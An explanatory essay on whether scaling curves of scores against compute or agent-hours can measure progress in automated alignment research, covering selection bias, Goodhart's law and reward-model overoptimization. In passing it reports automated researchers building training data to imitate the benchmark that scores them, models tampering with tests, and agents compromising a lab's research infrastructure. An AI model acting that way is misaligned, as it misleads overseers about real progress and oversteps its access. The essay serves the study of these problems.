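# Can a Scaling Curve Measure Progress in Automated Alignment Research?

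## Automated alignment research and what a scaling curve is

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Part of the problem concerns faults in current language models, which sometimes agree with a user's mistaken belief, make false statements under pressure, or pass a programming test by tampering with it. The other part concerns systems far more capable than any person. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asks how people could ensure that such systems follow human intent, when the usual training methods depend on people's ability to supervise them.

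An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It writes a command or some code, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and picks its next step. This often continues for hours without human involvement. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one round of this work. The agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what other agents have tried, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice as a short paper before it has any results. A second model checks the code against the rules. The agent then trains a small model for about half an hour on one GPU (the chip used for most AI computing), submits it to a separate program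 for scoring, posts the score to a shared forum and starts again. People choose the problem, the tests and the rules. The agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

Each round ends in a score, and a scaling curve plots these scores against a resource, such as agent-hours or compute (the amount of calculation the chips perform). Whether a rising curve measures progress in alignment depends on what each axis measures and how the points were obtained.

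### Why people want a curve

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work and align superintelligence. The company set aside a fifth of the compute it had secured by then and gave itself four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told the interviewer Daniel Filan that recruiting AI scales far better than recruiting people, because it only requires buying more GPUs. He hoped to automate 99 or 99.9% of the tasks and so get 10, 100 or 1,000 times the research output. If all tasks take about equally long and people still do one in a hundred, the same staff can carry out a hundred times as many projects. However, this multiple doesn't measure how much the extra output would advance alignment.

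Leike later moved to Anthropic and kept the goal. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he asks for a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describe an agent that "turns compute into alignment progress".

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI labor speeds up the building of ever more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labor, humans will probably run out of time. He therefore aims at an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike), meaning AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*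 (2026) rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over this work. It still calls for ways to turn more compute into better intent-following, honesty and monitoring, in order to steepen the "alignment line", which it argues is rising too slowly for the stakes.

All of these plans depend on knowing how much alignment progress a given amount of compute produces. With that estimate, a laboratory could decide how much hardware to reserve for safety and check whether its safety work was keeping up. But it is not yet clear what the vertical axis of such a curve should measure. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, contrasts alignment with other branches of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to lower a model's prediction error, and people who work on efficiency try to raise throughput, so both know what their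 job is and whether they are succeeding. An equivalent goal for alignment is harder to name. For example, curing models of reward hacking (raising a score by a route its designers would reject) without reducing their sycophancy would be good, but perhaps not "real" progress. Marks argues that without a metric, newcomers do not know what to work on and nobody can tell which research directions are succeeding.

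### The original scaling law

The curves that alignment researchers would like to have already exist for the training of language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss on unseen text falls with compute C along a power law:

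L = aC^(−b)

Here a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b log C, which is a straight line with slope −b. Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.050 when compute is spent optimally. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by a little over 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The law is useful because these returns, though small, are very regular.

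The line cannot continue indefinitely because the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Many fits therefore add a constant floor, L = aC^(−b) + c, for the part of the text that no model of the kind can predict. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this formula to small models trained with some 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, the company predicted the final loss with high accuracy. It also registered predictions for how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. These were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Even in the best case, then, a predictable loss did not make every ability that people cared about predictable. On one reasoning task, performance had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the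 trend.

A scaling curve should be called a scaling law only if a formula fitted to it predicts new points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. In practice, researchers refit the law for each family of models. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, uses least squares to fit a line to the logarithms of loss and compute, and compares newer designs against the line for ordinary language models.

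### What goes on the horizontal axis

Kaplan and colleagues could simply measure compute in floating-point operations. Plots of automated research use one of four quantities on the horizontal axis, and a reader who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion even if the plot is correct.

Agent-hours are the total hours that all the agents have worked. Wen and colleagues plot their score against agent-hours. Such a plot is meant to show whether a longer search by the same agents on the same problem keeps turning up better methods. The unit is loose, since an agent may spend an hour reading or running experiments on expensive chips.

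Total compute includes the agents' reasoning, every training run, the scoring and all the failed attempts. This axis suits someone with a budget who wants to know how much a gain costs. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) gives an example from testing, in which agents audited a model for a known misbehavior and the researchers recorded how much compute it took to bring the behavior out. When they added an agent that reviewed each wave of audits and suggested ideas for the next, the compute needed for an 80% chance of success fell by a factor of 2.2. A better method can thus shift the whole curve, which is a different kind of progress from moving along it.

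Wen and colleagues write that thousands of AARs could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but this holds only to the extent that experiments do not have to wait for one another. Eight agents working for a hundred hours and eight hundred agents working for one hour both log 800 agent-hours, but only the smaller team has time for a long series of experiments in which each builds on the results of the one before. Agents also duplicate each other's work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same experiment for general readers, reports that agents without separate starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

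Finally, one can hold the budget fixed and vary the agent's capability, to learn whether the next generation of models will do better alignment research than this one. Forecasters probably care most about this axis, because Leike's and Carlsmith's plans depend on the agents improving. It is also the hardest to plot, because capability has no natural unit and a more capable agent may be better at finding loopholes in the scoring as well as at finding methods. The agent's capability is also easy to confuse with that of the model under study. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* refers to the latter when it reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable.

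### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A deeper difficulty with the vertical axis is that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this would mean putting the AI where it could do serious harm and watching whether it did. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, which are quantities they can measure in place of ones they can't, such as a score on an honesty test or a technique's result on a weaker and safer model. Bowkis and colleagues note that capabilities research mostly avoids this problem because the properties it aims at are generally easy to measure, so a team can train a model, test it, change the training and repeat.

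Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it their target. Suppose an honesty score depends partly on how honest a model is and partly on incidental things, such as whether the model has seen questions in that format before. If nobody is trying to raise the score, differences in it may mostly reflect differences in honesty. Someone who tries anything that raises the score will pick up incidental gains along with real ones, and will pick up the incidental ones first if they are easier to get. AARs search hard for ways to raise their scores, and Chen and colleagues caught some of theirs building training data to imitate the benchmark that would score them. Leike expects the danger to grow as models become more capable. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that once people can no longer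 follow what a model does, aligning it will feel like hill-climbing (repeatedly keeping whatever changes raise a score) on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust.

Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, concludes that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. Marks agrees, but they disagree about whether anyone can name a good metric in advance. Ngo thinks that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve, so a field that chooses its metrics early will miss the important advances. Marks replies that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, and proposes measuring how often AI agents find flaws that researchers have planted in test models. Ryan Greenblatt likes the proposal but worries that the planted flaws would not resemble the kinds of misalignment that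 concern him most.

### Three kinds of research

A scaling curve's coverage of alignment research also depends on how much of that research can be measured numerically. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

"Number-go-up" work has a clear quantitative metric, such as language-model loss, the standard example. Some alignment research fits this description, such as reducing how often models flatter users or cheat on tests. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* urges researchers to recast more of their tasks this way, for instance by having agents filter training data and scoring them on how much they reduce misalignment per unit of compute.

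Evaluating what Carlsmith calls "normal science" also takes judgment. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was done well, how to interpret it, whether that interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. They have no single number to check, but they can run more experiments, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging such work. He puts much of empirical alignment research in this category.

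Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or futurism. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include clarifying how an AI system might become dangerous and devising ways to supervise systems that do not exist yet. People persistently disagree about such work, and he trusts their judgments of it less than their judgments of empirical work. Conceptual questions can become empirical, and some ideas about deceptive AI became testable once models grew capable enough. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first and using it to build better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

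Researchers can plot score against compute for number-go-up work. For the other two kinds, they can plot only indirect measures, such as a count of papers or a judge's grade.

### Four conditions

Language-model loss is an accepted measure of progress in prediction because it has properties that an alignment score may or may not share. A scaling curve should meet four conditions before anyone uses it to measure alignment progress.

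1. Its target stays fixed. The test items, the scorer and the meaning of the top and bottom of the scale have to be the same at the last point as at the first. Kaplan and colleagues scored their models on the same held-out text, meaning text that the models had not trained on. Alignment tests are less stable. Researchers replace them when models reach the ceiling, and the AI judges that grade many of them get updated.

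2. Its rise exceeds what selection among noisy scores would give. If an agent tries many equally good methods and each score contains some luck, the best score so far still climbs. Chen and colleagues warn of this in their own comparison with human researchers, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore biased upwards.

3. The gain transfers to measures that nobody optimized. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and otherwise improved in step. An AAR's method should likewise help on a hidden benchmark, another dataset or another model, and it does not always. Anthropic tried one on a production model and saw no statistically significant improvement. This condition is the main defense against Goodhart's law, though an incomplete one, because the measures that nobody optimized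 are themselves proxies.

4. New points can be predicted in advance. Someone has to fit the formula to the early part of the curve, write down what it implies for a larger budget, and only then spend the budget. A smooth rise is no substitute, least of all in a plot of the best score so far, which cannot fall whatever the agents do. A curve that fails only here may still be a sound record of progress already made, but a laboratory could not use it to work out what ten times the compute would buy.

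## Counting what automated researchers produce

The easiest numbers to put on the vertical axis are counts of the hours that agents work, the experiments they run, and the methods and papers they produce. A laboratory can read most of them from its logs. Some of these counts measure effort, meaning what goes into research, such as agent-hours or money for compute. Others measure output, meaning whatever comes out, good or bad: code, experiments, proposed methods, papers. A result is a finding that holds up and that someone can use, for example a training method that keeps a model honest on questions unlike the ones in the agents' tests. A simple identity relates the three:

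results = agent-hours × (outputs per agent-hour) × (results per output)

A count of effort gives the first factor, and a count of output gives the product of the first two. The last factor can fall while both counts rise. Suppose a team goes from 10 experiments a week to 100, while the share that produces a useful finding falls from one in five to one in fifty. Its output has grown tenfold, but it still gets two useful findings a week. The share will probably fall at least somewhat as the number of experiments grows, because a team that can run only ten will pick the most promising ones. The same applies to proposed methods. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601, most of which nobody will ever use.

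METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, ran into this problem when it surveyed technical workers about their AI tools. It asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved, because the two answers can differ. For instance, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than before, even though the dashboard matters little to the project.

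### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. The total includes agents that other agents launch. It measures effort, so three agents stuck on the same bug for eight hours would add three agent-workdays.

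OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes what the system can do once a person has chosen and framed the task, but it doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may need. In OpenAI's data for the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

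In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal, so agents may not account for all of the increase. It expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

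The company published new figures in November, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes. Agent runtime in October averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. These rates come closer to measuring results than runtime does. However, the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

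Such a shift can matter a lot when agents are much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same data that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three-quarters of the tasks were checks, the rate would be about 66%, with no improvement in the agents. The first condition for a useful curve, a fixed target, is therefore not met.

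None of the September figures separates alignment work from other research. OpenAI sorts its agents' tokens by activity, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Debugging an experiment on honesty therefore falls into the same class as debugging one on raw performance. The closest figure to a safety measure is for compute, and it doesn't measure what alignment research produced. After agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, OpenAI used most of its compute for reinforcement-learning experiments with its Astra-class models to test safety and security improvements until August 6, a period of two and a half weeks. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but its counts don't show how much it has used one that way.

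OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Under outputs, it lists lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index called the "OpenAI ECI". Only the index measures a result of the research, and it measures capability rather than alignment.

Other laboratories' figures have similar limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time, not by what the work achieved, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

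METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judges that AI assistance probably explains most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also about capabilities on clearly defined tasks, so it doesn't show that alignment research sped up by the same factor, or at all.

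### Is safety research keeping up?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suspect that automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. If models hide their misbehavior, for example, researchers may not be able to tell whether safety is improving. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. They proposed 14 metrics for companies and outsiders to track, four of which allow a comparison between safety and capabilities research.

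| Metric | What it records | Sign that safety is falling behind | Limits that Chan and colleagues state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | How well AI does work such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test | Scores rise faster on capabilities tasks than on safety tasks | Tasks are tidier than real research, can leak into training data and soon become too easy |
| Controlled trials | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | AI adds more on capabilities tasks | Trials cost a lot; people's skills vary, which makes trials hard to compare over time |
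| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of task | Pre-training teams report bigger gains than safety teams | Answers are subjective; people may leave out tasks they no longer see as their job |
| Headcount and performance by team | How many researchers each team has, how senior they are and how their performance varies | Safety teams change differently from other teams | Funding and strategy also affect headcount; code commits and similar measures can miss the most important work |

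In each case the evidence is the difference between two trends. A survey in which safety researchers report a 50% speed-up is hard to interpret alone, because people may overestimate how much a new tool helps them. But if pre-training researchers answer the same questions and report a 200% speed-up, a shared tendency to exaggerate would not by itself explain the gap. Chan and colleagues think surveys and AI scores are the easiest to start with.

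Comparing benchmark scores will require more safety tasks, because current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues ask for new ones in areas such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). This is the weakest part of their proposal as a test of their own suspicion. The safety tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks have clear scores, and AI is most likely to speed up those same tasks. Safety could then appear to keep pace because the comparison leaves out research that is hard to score. Surveys also cover that research, but only through people's impressions of it.

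Headcount is even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that human labor may become more valuable before full automation, so a company might hire more safety researchers either because AI helps them or because AI can't do their work.

### Time horizons

Where people's completion times are available, Chan and colleagues also want companies to report a time horizon. METR developed this measure to express an AI model's ability in human terms. It first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

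P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people take to complete a task, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, because the fraction equals one half when t = h. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR also reports the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter.

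Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update, that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate has proved more robust than the hours themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty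 for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Equal steps along a straight line on the usual logarithmic plot do not necessarily represent equal advances in ability.

Horizons also shrink when the work is messier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's researchers saw agents complete 46% of real tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, so the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success. He extrapolates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times the figure he gets from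 OpenAI's internal work, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes. Part of that gap comes from comparing the best model from any developer with OpenAI's own, and the ratio falls to 33 when Naam matches the models. Some of the real tasks may also be impossible to complete as stated, an objection he discusses.

Even an accurate time horizon would measure only what an agent can do, and a laboratory could use a 27-hour agent entirely for building larger models. The tasks used to measure time horizons also leave out much of alignment research. METR tried some of the missing tasks that depend on judgment, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays two of the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Alignment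 researchers routinely design evaluations and weigh arguments, and the second is close to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last long.

### AI-written papers and their graders

Reviewers can grade papers, and researchers have already plotted the grades against compute. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and several universities developed The AI Scientist, a system that takes a machine-learning topic, does the research and writes the paper. The first report on it, *The AI Scientist* (2024), put its output at hundreds of "medium-quality papers" a week. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which proposes ideas and discards those too similar to published work. It then runs experiments in several stages,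 building on the best attempt from each, and writes up the results.

Yamada and colleagues plot the average grade of these papers and find that it rises with the release date of the language model used. A second plot shows that the grade also rises when the system runs more experiments for each paper. With recent models, the papers come close to the borderline for a conference workshop, a small meeting with a lower bar than the conference itself.

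A language model gave all of these grades. The "Automated Reviewer" writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then acts as a senior reviewer and uses them to accept or reject the paper. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with the real ones on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected, so coin-flipping would score 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in its model's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier NeurIPS experiment that measured how well they agreed with one another.

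The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers have equal scores but tend to make opposite errors. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans. It rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for humans. Because it is lenient, the number of papers it accepts would be a poor guide to how many a conference would accept.

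A lenient grader can still rank better papers above worse ones, so leniency alone would not spoil the curves. A bigger worry is that the grader was checked only on papers by humans. People who write clear, well-organized papers have often done careful experiments too, so a grader can do fairly well on human papers by judging the writing. A newer language model may improve the writing faster than the science. Yamada and colleagues list faults in the system's papers that good prose could hide, including wrong implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations. To find out how much of the rise is real, people would have to grade papers from several generations of the system without knowing which model wrote them.

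Reviewers have so far graded three papers written entirely by an AI system. Yamada and colleagues chose which of the system's ideas and drafts to take forward, then submitted the papers to an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and if each of three papers had that chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. The team's own reviewers thought that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. The experiment shows that the system could write an acceptable workshop paper in 2025, but it can't confirm an upward trend.

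A finished paper may also leave its question unanswered. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the research questions of two unpublished human papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the human authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. A log would still show many hours of work and two manuscripts.

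### The backlog

Ideas produce no results until someone tests them. If AI makes it easier to come up with ideas but not to test them, testing and checking become the bottleneck. The Rundown AI suggests that laboratories may have to spend more time on replication and review as agents generate more candidate improvements.

Suppose a group used to think of 10 hypotheses a week and test all of them. With AI, it thinks of 30 a week and can test 15. The number of hypotheses has tripled, but the number of tests has risen by only half, and the backlog of untested hypotheses grows by 15 every week. The group is better off, but by much less than threefold.

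AARs run their own experiments, so untested ideas need not pile up in this way. Instead, experiments pile up waiting for someone to decide whether to believe them. OpenAI had this problem after it released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can settle many such doubts by translating a proof into a formal language so that a computer can check every step. No computer can check in that way whether an alignment experiment supports its conclusion, so a person has to read the code and the data, and tripling the number of agents doesn't add people to do this. Wen et al. and Chen et al. avoided most of this backlog by having a program score every method, so agents could make hundreds of attempts and people could examine only the best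 ones.

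## Why a best-so-far score rises and how much of the rise is real

When people look only at the best of several hundred scored methods, they select partly for luck. A best-so-far curve plots the result of this selection. Its height after n attempts is

B(n) = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where x₁ is the first method's score, x₂ the second's, and so on. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, averages this curve over a run to measure how early each agent makes its gains. B(n) can never fall, and luck alone can raise it a long way.

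### The best of many equal methods

Suppose every method has the same true quality and each score differs from it by a random error. The error comes from the limited number of test questions, chance in training and, where a model does the grading, variation in its grades. On a test of 400 questions, the score of a model that gets 80% right in the long run has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. If the errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected gap between the best score and the true quality depends only on the standard deviation of the errors and the number of attempts.

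| Methods tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true value | The same in points, if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

The best of 150 worthless variants therefore looks about 5 points better than the method they started from.

The curve can also look like progress when the methods aren't improving. The hundredth method still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating the 99 before it, so new records keep coming but get rarer, with four or five after the first attempt in a run of 150. For large n, the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 log n), which on a logarithmic axis looks like steady progress with slightly diminishing returns. A formula fitted to the first 100 attempts could predict the average course of the next 900 quite well, so a successful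 prediction doesn't show that a gain is real.

In practice the inflation is often smaller, because all the methods usually face the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score rises and no method gains an advantage. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. About half of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. If the same held for the 150 variants, the apparent gain would shrink from 5.3 points to about 3.7.

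### True gain plus error

Real methods differ in quality, so we can model a method's score as X = V + E, where V is its true gain over the starting point and E is the error. We assume V and E are independent and normal with mean zero. From this we can derive the expected true gain of a method that scored x.

Choose a number b so that V − bX has no correlation with X. The covariance of V and X is var(V), because V is independent of E, and the variance of X is var(V) + var(E). The right b is therefore var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so V − bX still averages zero once X is known. Hence

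E[V | X = x] = x · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where E[ ] stands for an expected value.

If both variances are 1, b is one half. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 is about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. On average, half of that, about 1.8, is true gain and the rest is luck. The search was still worthwhile, since a method picked at random gains nothing on average, and even with perfect measurement, the best of 100 would have gained only about 2.5.

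In this model the expected true gain stays proportional to the best score however long the search lasts. In real searches b falls, because easy improvements run out and later methods differ less in true quality while the errors stay as large. The average new proposal may also be worse than the current method, in which case a score should shrink toward that average rather than toward zero. Suppose the average proposal is 5 points worse than the current method, b is one half, and the best proposal scores 2 points above the current method. The best proposal's expected true gain is −5 + ½ × 7 = −1.5 points, so an agent that adopts it will report progress even though the change probably made the method worse.

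Hu and Tang saw both problems. In each round of their experiments, a model wrote four rewrites of an instruction, and a program scored them on a small set of questions that it reused from round to round. The researchers also scored rewrites on 600 held-out questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new ones beat the current instruction. When the program used 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite in its round was 1 to 51% of its measured advantage. In preregistered runs, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

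Some of the gains were large and real. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, a newer model gained 37 to 39 points of held-out accuracy at classifying questions, nearly all of it in the first round. When the same model started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions, its reported scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other. An AAR's curve is probably least reliable late in a search, after the obvious improvements have been made.

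### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, and selecting for high scores can then yield almost no true gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for errors that are independent of the true gain and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required score rises without limit, the expected true gain of the methods that reach it falls back to the average for all methods.

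This is because an extreme score usually combines a good method with good luck when errors are normal, but usually comes from one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. Such an error could have happened to any method, so the score carries hardly any information about V. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent and have very light tails, the expected true gain keeps growing with the required score, provided that true gains have no upper limit.

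Bugs in a scoring program can have much the same effect as heavy tails. Suppose that, in the example with equal variances, each method also has a 1% chance of getting a perfect score from a bug, whatever its quality. With 10 attempts, the top method's expected true gain is about 1.0. With 100, at least one method has probably hit the bug, and the expected gain drops to about 0.65. With 1,000, a method that hit the bug almost certainly wins, and the expected gain is close to zero, even though the best-so-far curve keeps rising throughout. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, found such bugs while testing research agents. Faulty evaluation code produced perfect scores, and the search could make no further progress.

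Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models (models that score answers as a stand-in for human judgment) and found mostly light ones. But light tails don't guarantee that high scorers are better if the error depends on the true gain. In one of their examples, scores are noisy for middling candidates and exact for all others, and middling candidates get the highest scores. AARs could easily create such a dependence. For example, training a model on imitations of the benchmark may raise the error while reducing the true gain.

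### The laws of overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far optimization can go before it does harm. Because human judgments would have cost too much, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgments, then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher on the proxy.

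They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed two formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early rise in true reward, and β sets the later decline. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the true reward peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the true reward is back where it started. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a plot of it would not show the decline.

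Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000. It held, so it was a scaling law in the strict sense. They also derived the formula for true gain plus error and noted that this formula can't explain why the true reward peaks and then declines, because it makes the true reward rise whenever the proxy score does. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the proxy had trained on. For instance, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and true value were not independent in these experiments.

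Later work has confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula has half the error of a quadratic curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the damage, but each round helps less than the last.

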